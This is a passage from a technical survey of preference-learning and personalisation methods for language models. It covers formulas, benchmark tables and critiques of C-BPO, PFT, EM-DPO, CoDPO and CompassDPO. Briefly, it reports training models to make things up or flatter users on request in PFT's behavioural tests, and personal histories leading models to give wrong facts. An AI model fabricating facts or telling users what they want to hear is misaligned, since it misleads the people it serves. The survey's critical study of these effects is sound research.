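The effect on a single trait, such as mentioning the price, can be worked out by hand. Let $f_t$ be the share of the target user's texts that have the trait, and $f_a$ the share of the auxiliary users' texts that do. Hold the reference point fixed, assume the floor is inactive, and suppose that training can move texts with this trait independently of all others. If $u$ is the distance of these texts from the reference point, their part of the loss is

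$$f_t\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big]+\frac{f_a-\alpha f_t}{1-\alpha}\big[-\log\sigma(-u)\big]$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the point where the trait settles:

$$\sigma(u^*)=\frac{f_t(1-\alpha)}{f_t(1-2\alpha)+f_a}$$

A value of 0.5 means that texts with the trait stay at the reference point. At higher values they rise above it, and at lower values they fall below it.

| Trait in Anna's reviews | $f_t$ | $f_a$ | Uncorrected | Corrected, α = 0.4 |
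|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always present, fairly rare in others' | 1 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Always present, common in others' | 1 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Always present in everyone's | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fairly rare, always present in others' | 0.4 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

In the first row, Anna always mentions the price, and so do 40% of the other reviews. The uncorrected loss treats those reviews as evidence against the trait, which keeps the trait at 0.71. With the correction, $f_a-\alpha f_t$ is zero, so there is no penalty and the trait keeps rising. If fewer than 40% of the other reviews mentioned the price, the penalty would become a reward.

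The third row covers the good habits that motivated the method, such as naming the product. The correction has no effect here, because subtracting Anna's share reduces the penalty by 40% and dividing by $1-\alpha$ restores it. Neither loss lowers the trait below the reference point, but both support it less than fine-tuning on Anna's texts alone would.

When a trait is more common in the others' reviews than in Anna's, it falls further with the correction than without it. This is worrying when the trait is desirable, because neither loss separates Anna's mistakes from her style. If 80% of Anna's reviews get the facts right and 95% of the others' do, accurate reviews settle at 0.46 without the correction and 0.43 with it.

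In this simplified case, both losses reinforce a trait if and only if the target user has it more often than other users, and the correction only magnifies the difference. At the first step, when every implicit reward is zero, the corrected gradient equals the uncorrected gradient divided by $1-\alpha$. The correction therefore protects a partly shared trait if it is more typical of the target user, whether or not the trait is good.

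Real histories are also limited samples. A phrase that Anna would use but has never written has an $f_t$ of zero. If it appears in the auxiliary texts, both losses push it down without limit, unless the floor stops C-BPO.

### Results on headlines, titles and reviews

Ma and colleagues tested C-BPO on five tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, two benchmarks built from texts by identifiable authors. The model had to write news headlines, titles for scholarly papers, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts in the style of a particular person. The main tests used Mistral-7B. Before personalising it, they trained an adapter on the task with data from people other than the target user. They then ran KTO, BCO and C-BPO for three passes each through the data, with equal numbers of target and auxiliary texts.

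The scores use ROUGE, which measures how many words a generated text shares with the one the person wrote for that prompt. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L, shown in the table, measures the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. OPPU fine-tunes an adapter on the target user's history alone. CoPE uses DPO, with the user's text as the winner and a generated text as the loser.

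| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task adapter, not personalised | 0.204 | 0.122 | 0.107 | 0.179 | 0.456 |
| OPPU (fine-tuning) | 0.218 | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.182 | 0.454 |
| CoPE (DPO) | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.461 |
| KTO | 0.229 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.173 | 0.431 |
| BCO | 0.231 | 0.132 | 0.112 | 0.179 | 0.443 |
| C-BPO | 0.269 | 0.154 | 0.118 | 0.198 | 0.481 |

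Treating other people's texts as plain disapprovals usually lowered scores. Counting both ROUGE measures, KTO scored below fine-tuning in nine of ten comparisons and BCO in eight. On paper titles, both scored below even the adapter with no personal data. C-BPO scored highest in nine of the ten comparisons, and CoPE narrowly beat it in the other. C-BPO also had the highest average over the five tasks on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Some differences are small, and the scores have no confidence intervals.

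More auxiliary data helped only users with long histories. Ma and colleagues took the 40 users with the most texts and varied the fraction of each history they used and the ratio of auxiliary to target texts. A ratio of 1.5 did worse than a ratio of 1 when they used less than half of the history, and better only when they used more. The separate moving averages mattered most with a short history and a ratio of 1.5, where C-BPO without them did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

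### Does the correction work by protecting shared habits?

Ma and colleagues varied the overlap by choosing auxiliary texts whose vectors were closest to the target user's or farthest from them, or by choosing texts at random. On paper titles, BCO scored 0.421 with the most similar texts, 0.443 with random ones and 0.445 with the most different. C-BPO scored 0.464, 0.481 and 0.489, in the same order. The best value of $\alpha$ was higher for similar texts than for different ones, as the theory predicts, and the estimated $\alpha$ for random texts was close to the best value.

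But C-BPO's lead over BCO hardly depended on the overlap. On paper titles, the lead was 0.043 with similar texts, 0.038 with random ones and 0.044 with different ones. It was also nearly constant for reviews and Reddit posts. Only headlines showed a clearly larger lead with similar texts (0.024, against 0.017 with different ones). If the correction helped mainly by preserving shared habits, the lead should be largest where habits overlap most. The results fit at least as well with the simpler effect in the worked case, where the correction magnifies whatever sets the target user apart.

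Ma and colleagues also measured the effect on shared habits more directly. They fine-tuned a model on a group of similar users, picked one at random as the target, and personalised the model with the rest as auxiliary users. BCO made the tokens in the others' texts noticeably less likely, while C-BPO left their probabilities higher and more stable. Because the group's members wrote alike, they conclude that C-BPO preserved what the members had in common. But the floor could produce the same result by switching off the push against auxiliary texts, whatever those texts contain. Running the loss with the floor but without the subtraction wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because $\ell^-$ alone never falls below zero. A better comparison would be BCO with a smaller weight on the disapproved texts, or with a rule that stops penalising them after a certain point.

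### What the ROUGE scores measure

A high ROUGE score means that the model used many of the same words as the person, not that the person would be satisfied with the result. They could like a headline that shares almost no words with their own. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) argues that even automatic metrics that compare meanings instead of words can't capture a user's subjective preferences or allow for several valid personalised answers.

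ROUGE is also only moderately good at detecting an author's style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics by comparing a sample of someone's writing with two other texts, one by the same author. ROUGE-1 identified the right text 69.5% of the time and ROUGE-L 67.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. When both texts were model-written and only one was produced with a sample of the author's writing, the figures fell to 61.3% and 63.1%. LaMP compares each output with the author's own text for the same prompt, so better content can also raise the score.

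*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) compared 32 metrics with human ratings in ten languages. It didn't test ROUGE, but other simple measures of text overlap had almost no correlation with ratings of style (0.06 for edit distance). These measures became competitive with language-model judges after they were calibrated against human ratings. The C-BPO experiments don't include this calibration.

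A method can improve people's ratings without moving its output closer to the user's own words, as measured by ROUGE, and the reverse may also happen. *CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained one adapter for each group of similar users and then a small vector for each individual. On headlines, the group adapter alone raised ROUGE-1 only from 0.146 to 0.148, yet human ratings rose by 72.7%. On paper titles, people rated the full method's output 10.5% higher than the papers' original titles.

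Even a perfect measure of how someone writes would not fully capture how they want an assistant to answer. Anna's reviews are terse, but she may still want a detailed answer when she asks how to sleep better. Ma and colleagues list dialogue and recommendation among the uses that still need testing.

### Disapprovals that nobody gave

The auxiliary users never disapproved of anything, and Anna never saw their texts. The negative labels come entirely from the developer's assumption that other people's writing is, on balance, less suitable for her. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) warns of a similar mistake with signals such as copying a response. A user who doesn't copy a response may still like it, so treating every uncopied response as bad creates false negatives. It adds that positive-unlabelled learning often assumes unbiased data, but people are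 more likely to leave a signal in some situations than in others.

Song and colleagues argue that contrasting a user's text with random texts mixes up topic and style. Instead, they give the group's adapter the same prompt that the user responded to, and treat its output as the losing response and the user's text as the winner. Both texts then have the same subject, so the difference is more likely to reflect the individual's style. However, the user hasn't rejected the generated text either.

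Ma and colleagues list the choice of $\alpha$ as a limitation because results depend on it and their estimate is only an initial one. They also acknowledge that C-BPO needs a central store of other people's raw texts, so it can't be used where privacy requires those texts to stay on each person's device. Song and colleagues reduce the personal part of the model to a vector of 128 numbers that can be stored on the device, but training the group adapters still requires pooling the histories of each group's members.

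## Training on opposite preferences with the preference stated

Some users want the short sleep answer, *a*, and others want the detailed one, *b*. The simplest way for one model to serve both groups is to state the preference in the prompt, for example "this user likes short answers" or "this user likes detail". The two groups' labels then belong to different prompts and no longer conflict. GDPO similarly has the model state a belief before responding, while C-BPO keeps a separate adapter for each user.

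### Two inputs and two targets

Let $s$ be +1 when the prompt asks for short answers and −1 when it asks for detail, and write the margin between *a* and *b* as $m=u+sv$. The number $u$ is the model's lean towards *a* whatever the prompt says, and $v$ is how far the stated preference shifts the margin. If a share $p$ of the labels come from people who like short answers, and everyone labels consistently, the average DPO loss is

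$$\mathcal{L}=-p\log\sigma(v+u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(v-u)$$

At the start of training, $u$ and $v$ are both zero. With $p$ at 0.6, the slope of the loss is −0.1 in $u$ and −0.5 in $v$. The two groups' labels mostly cancel in $u$, as they do in ordinary DPO, but they all push $v$ up. As $v$ grows, the loss approaches zero, whereas without the stated preference it can't fall below 0.67.

Stating the preference in the prompt resolves the conflict only if the model responds to the statement and the statement is correct. If one label in ten under each statement comes from someone with the opposite taste, the margin settles at 2.20 in favour of the stated preference, as it does for any pair with a 90% majority. If the statements are assigned at random, both prompts get a 60 to 40 split, and the conflict is as strong as it was without them.

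Stating a preference can also help without any training. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* describes ConflictScope, a tool that generates clashes between values, and reports that adding a detailed ordering of values to a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) improved agreement with that ordering by 14%.

### Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning

Wang, Lin and colleagues, in *Personalization Under Value Conflict*, describe Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT), a 2026 method that trains one model on both sides of a contradiction. Each scenario $x$ appears with two opposite preference descriptions, $c_+$ and $c_-$, and a response that fits each, $y_+$ and $y_-$. The joint loss is

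$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\lambda_+\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x,c_+)-\lambda_-\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x,c_-)$$

Both terms are ordinary supervised fine-tuning losses. PFT therefore has no separate negative signal, and a response loses probability only because others gain it.

If the prompt left out the preference, the result would depend on the weights, because the model would learn to write $y_+$ with probability $\lambda_+/(\lambda_++\lambda_-)$. With the preference stated, a flexible enough model reaches the same solution for any positive weights. In a test, Qwen2.5-3B did poorly when either weight was zero, and even a small weight considerably improved results on the neglected side. Setting both weights to 1 worked best when the model had to select every option that fitted the preference.

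Training could also alternate between the two sides, but the second step would then start from parameters that the first had changed. The result would depend on the order, by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate. Adding the two losses before each step avoids this dependence.

The researchers built a dataset called Value Conflict Dilemma (VCD) by having GPT-4o write scenarios about everyday decisions, each with two to five options. Each option expresses one side of a contrast: risk-taking or risk-averse, competitive or collaborative, immediate or delayed gratification, intuitive or analytical. Human annotators checked 200 scenarios and agreed with over 98% of the labels. They judged which side an option expresses, not which option they preferred, so the dataset contains no conflicting feedback from real users.

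A second set of questions covers three behaviours and their opposites: hallucination (making things up), caring only about short-term reward, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In the multiple-choice test, an answer is correct if it fits the stated preference. For open-ended answers, GPT-4o-mini scores the fit from 0 to 10. Human annotators considered 83% of a sample of these scores reasonable, but seeing each score first may have swayed them. They also noticed that GPT-4o-mini tended to favour fluent writing.

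The baselines were the untrained model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, the related method CPO, and CAA, which adjusts a model's internal activations instead of its parameters. The table gives the main results for Llama-3.1-8B on the behavioural questions.

| Training | Correct for $c_+$ | Correct for $c_-$ | Average | Open-ended, $c_+$ | Open-ended, $c_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.67% | 58.00% | 71.33% | 7.77 | 8.23 |
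| Fine-tuning on $c_+$ only | 99.33% | 32.00% | 65.67% | 8.37 | 8.16 |
| Fine-tuning on $c_-$ only | 48.00% | 94.67% | 71.33% | 8.50 | 8.26 |
| Fine-tuning on both | 98.67% | 94.67% | 96.67% | 8.63 | 8.18 |
| DPO on both | 95.33% | 92.67% | 94.00% | 8.93 | 8.30 |
| PFT | 98.67% | 94.67% | 96.67% | 8.69 | 8.29 |

PFT's two headline results, "up to 96.6%" accuracy and "the highest" open-ended score of 8.69, both come from these questions, not from VCD. Ordinary fine-tuning on both sides has the same accuracy, and DPO has higher open-ended scores on both sides. The 8.69 is also an odd result to highlight, since a high score on the $c_+$ side means that the model followed instructions to make things up, think short-term or flatter the user.

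In the table, including both $c_+$ and $c_-$ in the training data matters most. A model fine-tuned only on $c_+$ gets 32% when the prompt asks for $c_-$, which is worse than no training.

PFT does better on other tests. On VCD, Llama's accuracy was 88.9% with PFT, 87.0% with DPO on both sides and 86.6% with fine-tuning on both sides. On the behavioural questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 77.3%, 71.0% and 68.0% respectively. The reason is not obvious, because with both weights at 1 and the same examples, PFT has the same total loss as ordinary fine-tuning. The gain must come from putting both sides in the same training step or from differences in the training texts, which for PFT include reasoning written by another model.

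Multiple-choice accuracy may also overstate how well a model will do when it writes freely. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, open-ended tests showed models giving less support to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal values such as user autonomy, than multiple-choice tests did.

PFT personalises the model by inferring a preference vector from a short user history, three examples in this test, and using it as part of the prompt. In the method's theory, the vector is a weighted mix of the known preference descriptions, so a user can fall between two poles. The researchers report a 44.76% improvement in user-specific alignment over models trained on a single preference, measured by classification accuracy and human ratings of open-ended answers. But single-preference models fail on the opposite preference, as the table shows, so they are easy to beat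 on a mixed set of users. Giving the same three examples to a model fine-tuned on both preferences would be a fairer test of the inference.

### Assigning users to hidden groups

Most feedback arrives without a stated preference. One solution is to assume that users belong to a few hidden groups and infer each user's group from the labels they give. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) does this with EM-DPO, which alternates between sorting users into groups and training one policy per group.

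In the sorting step, the probability that user $i$ belongs to group $k$ is

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{label}_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{label}_{ij})}$$

where $\eta_k$ is the group's share of all users and $P_k$ is the probability that group $k$'s policy gives to the user's $j$th label. Suppose two groups are equally common. Members of one pick the short answer 80% of the time, and members of the other pick it 20% of the time. Each short pick multiplies the odds of the first group by 4, and each detailed pick divides them by 4. After one short pick, a user has an 80% chance of belonging to the first group. After three short picks and one detailed pick, the chance is 94%.

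The training step updates every policy on every user's labels, weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$, and sets $\eta_k$ to the average of the $\gamma_{ik}$. The policies must start different, because identical policies would have the same weight for each user and receive the same update. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin with a simple clustering of the users. The labels must be grouped by user, but the users can be anonymous.

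The developer also has to choose the number of groups. Chidambaram and colleagues used validation data to help them choose four groups for each of their two datasets, although one dataset contained only three simulated personalities.

### What pairs cannot reveal

Sorting users requires labels that carry evidence of the groups, and pairwise labels may carry none. In the proof, a person's reward for a response is $w\cdot\psi$, where $\psi$ lists the response's features, such as length and warmth, and $w$ is how much the person values each. Suppose half the population has weights $w$ and the other half has exactly opposite weights, $-w$. If *a* and *b* differ in their features by $d$, the share of people who prefer *a* is

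$$\tfrac12\sigma(w\cdot d)+\tfrac12\sigma(-w\cdot d)=\tfrac12$$

The labels for each pair split evenly, as they would if nobody had a preference. If each person gives only one label, we can't distinguish a population with opposite preferences from one with no preference, even with an unlimited number of people.

By the same algebra, if 60% of people like short answers and 40% like detail equally strongly, the labels for every pair split as they would if 20% liked short answers and 80% were indifferent. A developer who saw the labels could conclude that some people like short answers and nobody dislikes them. Shirali and colleagues proved that, without information about the annotators, no estimator that minimises an average loss can reliably recover how much people's rewards vary.

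Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal the split. Let *c* be a medium-length answer, and give *a*, *c* and *b* length scores of −1, 0 and +1. If everyone is indifferent, each answer gets a third of the choices. If half the people have a weight of 2 on length and half have −2, *a* and *b* get 44% each and *c* gets 12%, even though people would still divide evenly between any two of the answers. Few choose *c* because people strongly prefer either shorter or longer answers.

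Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. With infinitely many people, one choice each from at least three options is enough to identify the whole distribution of $w$. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that choices follow the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry model. It has three further conditions:

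- Extreme weights must be rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it. Normal and uniform distributions qualify.
- The features of each option must vary continuously in every direction around zero, so that the data can separate a taste for length from, say, a taste for warmth.
- People's weights must be independent of the prompts and responses they see.

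A live product does not meet the last condition, because users write their own prompts, and people who like short answers may ask different questions from other users. The choice model could also be wrong. If people pick *c* because it looks like a safe compromise, the population will seem less divided than it is.

The "necessity of ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle applies only when each person supplies very little data. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied pairs from one person identify that person's weights, but the number of pairs must grow with the number of features, which they consider impractical for realistic reward models. Asking each person the same question twice can still settle simple cases, because people with firm tastes repeat their answers more often than indifferent people do. How far this extends is partly an open question because, according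 to *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022), researchers don't fully understand when a mixture of Bradley–Terry models can be recovered, even from perfect data.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory by simulating users with three personalities, the second of which was the exact opposite of the first. Each user made one choice between phrases, and the researchers trained Mistral 7B on these choices. The table shows how often the policies ranked new choices correctly.

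| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO policies, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy on the two opposite personalities, but it stayed far below what was possible with known groups and much more data. Part of the gain may come from a choice among three containing more information than a choice between two. The scores are also inflated, because for each personality the researchers picked whichever policy did best on that personality's own evaluation data. A new user would first have to be matched to a policy.

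When simulated users from four countries each answered 32 survey questions, EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a single policy and 74.0% when the countries were known. Inferring the hidden groups made little difference because even knowing the true groups raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

### New users and wrong guesses

Inferring a user's preference is worthwhile only if the guesses are right more often than a fixed default. If 60% of users want short answers, a model that guesses correctly 55% of the time does worse than one that ignores users' histories and always answers briefly.

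How much a new user's first label should count depends on how often people choose the kind of answer they prefer. If they do so 80% of the time, choosing the detailed answer once raises the chance that the user wants detail from 40% to 73%, and the model should switch to detailed answers. If they do so only 55% of the time, the chance rises to 45%, and the model should keep answering briefly until it has more evidence.

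Singh, Hsu and colleagues train a model for this situation using few-shot preference optimization, which treats each user as a small learning problem in which the model must infer the user's reward function from a few labelled preferences. Everyday conversation gives less clear evidence of preferences than labels do. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models followed preferences much less well as conversations grew longer and users expressed their wishes less directly, and that applying a known preference to a new kind of request was even harder.

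### Preferences that change

EM-DPO assumes that a user stays in one group. If someone picks short answers 20 times and then starts to want detail, they would have to pick detailed answers 20 times just to return the sorting formula's odds to their starting point. Giving old labels less weight would speed this up, but it would also weaken what the model has learned about stable preferences. *S2Pref*, a dataset in *Beyond Static Profiles* (2026), therefore separates stable preferences from situational ones, so that a request for brevity from someone rushing to work doesn't change how the model answers them when they have more time.

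In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice lasting changes in a user's preferences, using six months of simulated conversation for each of 360 users. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks, but mentions only the new job. The model must choose among five responses, one of which fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. All 25 picked the outdated response more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong responses.

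The absolute scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. Some questions may also be impossible to answer by deduction, since many new chief executives still enjoy Socratic discussion. Only some histories include later conversations that express the new preference.

Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not improve it, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem. This is a reason for products to ask users what they prefer, or at least to let them see and correct the preference on file.

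To make the simulation realistic, Li, Paranjape and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned experience might affect, and rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be the ordinary inconsistency of people rating the same thing twice.

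### Questions that preference should not decide

A user's taste can reasonably determine how long an answer about sleep is, but not whether a claim about sleeping tablets is true. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies factual questions that a model answers correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it. Its benchmark, PFQABench, has 500 questions that require the history and 500 that should have the same answer for everyone.

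In one experiment, language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters played learners and questioned larger models about 100 facts the learners didn't know. The learners ended up 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model had access to a personal history. Because the learners were models, the size of the effect on people is unknown.

Sun and colleagues propose correcting the model while it is answering. A small classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates how likely it is that the user's history is distorting a fact. If the likelihood is high, one version of the method subtracts the change in activations that the history caused. Across several models and personalisation methods, the correction raised the combined score for factual and personal questions, as judged by a language model, by more than 50% on average.

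Training on stated preferences could make the problem worse if the developer treats truth as one more preference. PFT's behavioural questions do this when they reward a model for making things up on request. The paired format can instead teach the model to vary only the length of a factual answer, if the developer keeps both preference descriptions but requires the same facts in both responses.

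## Down-weighting, reversing or replacing conflicting pairs

When the data include no stated preference that could be added to the prompt, a developer can look for pairs whose labels conflict with another signal, such as a second criterion or the model's own ranking. Training can then give such a pair less weight, treat its label as reversed, or replace its preferred response with a better one.

### Less weight for pairs that fail a second criterion

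In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) study datasets in which each response also has its own score, for example for length, safety or correctness. They call a pair a conflict pair if the preferred response has the worse score, and a matching pair otherwise. If the developer wants short answers, a label preferring the detailed sleep answer, *b*, to the short one, *a*, creates a conflict pair. The conflict is between someone's choice and the developer's criterion, not between two people.

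Conflict pairs can make a model worse on the second criterion, which Liu and Yan call constraint drift. They give each response a cost that rises as its score on that criterion gets worse. Learning from a conflict pair tends to raise the expected cost of the model's responses, and learning from a matching pair tends to lower it. The expected cost drifts upwards if the first effect outweighs the second.

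At the first training step every margin is zero, so DPO gives every pair the same weight. If a given difference in cost also has about the same effect in both kinds of pair, the balance depends only on the data. Let $p_c$ be the share of conflict pairs, and let $\overline{\Delta c}_{\text{match}}$ and $\overline{\Delta c}_{\text{conf}}$ be the average size of the cost difference in matching and conflict pairs. The balance threshold is then approximately

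$$\rho^*=\frac{(1-p_c)\,\overline{\Delta c}_{\text{match}}}{p_c\,\overline{\Delta c}_{\text{conf}}}$$

Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs people preferred the longer answer, which was 200 words longer on average, and in the other 40 they preferred the shorter one, which was 150 words shorter on average. The threshold is the total length difference in the 40 matching pairs divided by the total in the 60 conflict pairs, or 6,000/12,000 = 0.5. Because this is below 1, the method predicts that DPO will lengthen the answers, and that giving the conflict pairs an average weight of 0.5 would stop this. At 1 or above, the matching pairs are strong enough to prevent drift, and the method leaves DPO unchanged.

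The method, Conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO), gives matching pairs a weight of 1 and conflict pairs a weight of $\exp(-(d/\tau)^8)$, where $d$ is the difference in score. It sets $\tau$ so that the average weight of the conflict pairs equals $\rho^*$. The high power makes the weighting almost a cut-off at $\tau$. A pair with a difference of half of $\tau$ keeps 99.6% of its weight, one at $\tau$ keeps 37%, and one at 1.5 times $\tau$ keeps almost none.

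These weights also change the outcome when people disagree about one pair. If a share $p$ of the labels prefer the costlier response and each has weight $w$, the margin in its favour settles at

$$m^*=\ln\frac{wp}{1-p}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above $1/(1+w)$. With $w$ at 0.5, the detailed answer needs more than two-thirds of the labels, so training would push the model towards the short answer even if 60% of the labels favoured the detailed one.

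The balance moves during training because the margins, and therefore DPO's weights, stop being equal. On HelpSteer2, Liu and Yan found that the threshold fell from 0.71 to 0.60 during ordinary DPO training. CoDPO therefore adds a second correction, a margin shift. Let $s$ be the margin of the preferred response over the rejected one, and $\Delta c$ its cost minus the rejected one's. The loss for a pair is

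$$-w\log\sigma(s+\beta\lambda\,\Delta c)$$

For a conflict pair, $\Delta c$ is positive, so the loss treats the pair as partly learned and gives it less weight. At a margin of zero, a shift of 1 lowers the pair's DPO weight from 0.5 to 0.27, while a shift of −1 raises a matching pair's weight to 0.73. Every 500 steps, the method estimates the expected cost on the training pairs and increases $\lambda$ if the cost has risen, up to a limit calculated from the data.

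Liu and Yan compared CoDPO with ordinary DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the table, drift is the change in expected cost from before training. The preference score is the average probability the model gives the preferred response, after its probabilities for the two responses are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Dataset | Cost | Drift, DPO | Drift, CoDPO | Preference score before training | DPO | CoDPO |
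|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Length in characters | +59 | +18.7 | 0.454 | 0.566 | 0.640 |
| GSM8K | Wrong answer | +0.129 | +0.082 | 0.351 | 0.453 | 0.551 |
| ARC | Wrong answer | +0.055 | +0.046 | 0.439 | 0.532 | 0.622 |
| Math-Calc | Wrong answer | +0.071 | +0.066 | 0.420 | 0.652 | 0.757 |

CoDPO reduced drift by 68% on HelpSteer2 but only 7% on Math-Calc, a set of arithmetic problems where the preferred answer contains more calculations. On the three datasets with right and wrong answers, wrong answers were still more probable than before training. The threshold was more reliable as a warning, correctly predicting on six datasets whether DPO would cause drift. One of these was a safety dataset where only 2.5% of pairs conflicted and no correction was needed.

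The figures in the table come from existing pairs, not newly written answers. When a judge model compared new answers to HelpSteer2 prompts, it rated CoDPO and DPO equal in 75.5% of cases, preferred CoDPO in 14.1% and preferred DPO in 10.5%.

Discarding all conflict pairs prevented drift but kept only 7% to 41% of DPO's gain in preference score on these four datasets. Conflict pairs evidently contain much of the information about what people prefer, which is a reason to reduce their weight instead of removing them.

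### Keeping the pairs on which the criteria agree

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, do remove pairs, and report better results from training on the rest. They used UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. They labelled each pair by one of these criteria, chosen at random. A label conflicts if it disagrees with the overall preference. They built datasets with 10%, 20% and 30% conflicting labels by changing how often they drew each criterion.

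They then trained a reward model for each criterion and scored each pair with the other three criteria's models. For each model, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the labelled winner's. A pair's preference divergence is the sum of these three differences with the sign reversed, so it is negative when the other criteria support the label on balance. For example, differences of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 give a divergence of −1.1. They kept the 30% of pairs with the lowest divergence and trained on them with ordinary DPO.

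The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with another model as judge. A score of 1 means the model did as well as one trained with DPO on the dataset's overall preferences.

| Training data | 10% conflict | 20% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Random 30% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Best 30% by a single reward model | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| 30% with lowest divergence | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.21 |

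More conflict hurt training on all the pairs but had little effect on training on the selected subsets. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping every pair and using each pair's divergence to shift the margin, much as CoDPO uses cost. This method scored 1.25 at 10% conflict and 1.09 at 30%.

Removing conflict can't fully explain the gain. At 10% conflict the method discards 70% of the pairs, so most of the discarded labels agree with the overall preference. Training on a subset selected with a single reward model, which doesn't score the criteria separately, also worked well. Both methods favour pairs with one clearly better response, and such pairs may be easier to learn from whether or not the discarded pairs conflict.

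### Reversing a label that contradicts the model

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, use no second criterion. Their method treats a pair as suspect if the model's own implicit rewards rank it against the label. With $s$ again the margin of the labelled winner over the loser, the method mixes the loss for the observed label with the loss for the swapped one:

$$\tilde\ell=(1-w)\big[-\log\sigma(s)\big]+w\big[-\log\sigma(-s)\big]$$

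The mixing weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. Holding it fixed and using $\sigma(s)=1-\sigma(-s)$, the slope is

$$\frac{d\tilde\ell}{ds}=-(1-w)\,\sigma(-s)+w\,\sigma(s)=w-\sigma(-s)$$

While $w$ is below $\sigma(-s)$, the slope is negative and training still pushes in the label's direction, though less strongly. At $w=\sigma(-s)$ the pair has no effect, and above that the push reverses. This threshold is 0.5 when the margin is 0, 0.73 when it is −1 and 0.88 when it is −2. The further the margin goes against the label, the larger the weight needed to reverse the push.

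To select pairs, CompassDPO calculates how much swapping each pair's label would lower the loss. This gain equals $-s$, so it is positive only when the margin $s$ is negative. The sparsemax function divides a total of 1 among the pairs with the largest gains in a batch and gives the others 0. CompassDPO multiplies these shares by the batch size and by a budget, 0.3 by default, and caps each result at 1.

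In a batch of 32 pairs, the shares are multiplied by 9.6. If two pairs are selected with equal shares, each gets 4.8, which is capped at 1, so both labels are fully reversed. At a margin of −2, this mainly cancels the original label, because the original push has a weight of 0.88 and the reversed push only 0.12.

The method starts mixing only after the first 30% of training because early margins are unstable. Without this delay, it could do worse than DPO. It also limits the influence of high losses by pulling the highest 30% in each batch partway down to a common threshold.

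Liu and colleagues trained four models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters on safety labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4.1 mini compared the models' responses with the dataset's preferred responses, and CompassDPO had a higher win rate than DPO on all four models. It also beat Dr.DPO, an earlier DPO variant designed for unreliable labels, by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. To test robustness, Liu and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30% of the training labels for Pythia-2.8B.

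| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flipped | Unsafe answers, no flips | Unsafe answers, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO performed best throughout, but it already had most of its lead over DPO with no labels flipped. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rate fell by 4.8 points, compared with 2.4 for DPO. Its results on unsafe answers worsened less, by 9 points compared with 12 for DPO. In separate tests of the method's two parts, limiting high losses helped more than mixing labels. The evidence for reversal itself is therefore weaker than it appears from the overall results.

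### Replacing the preferred response

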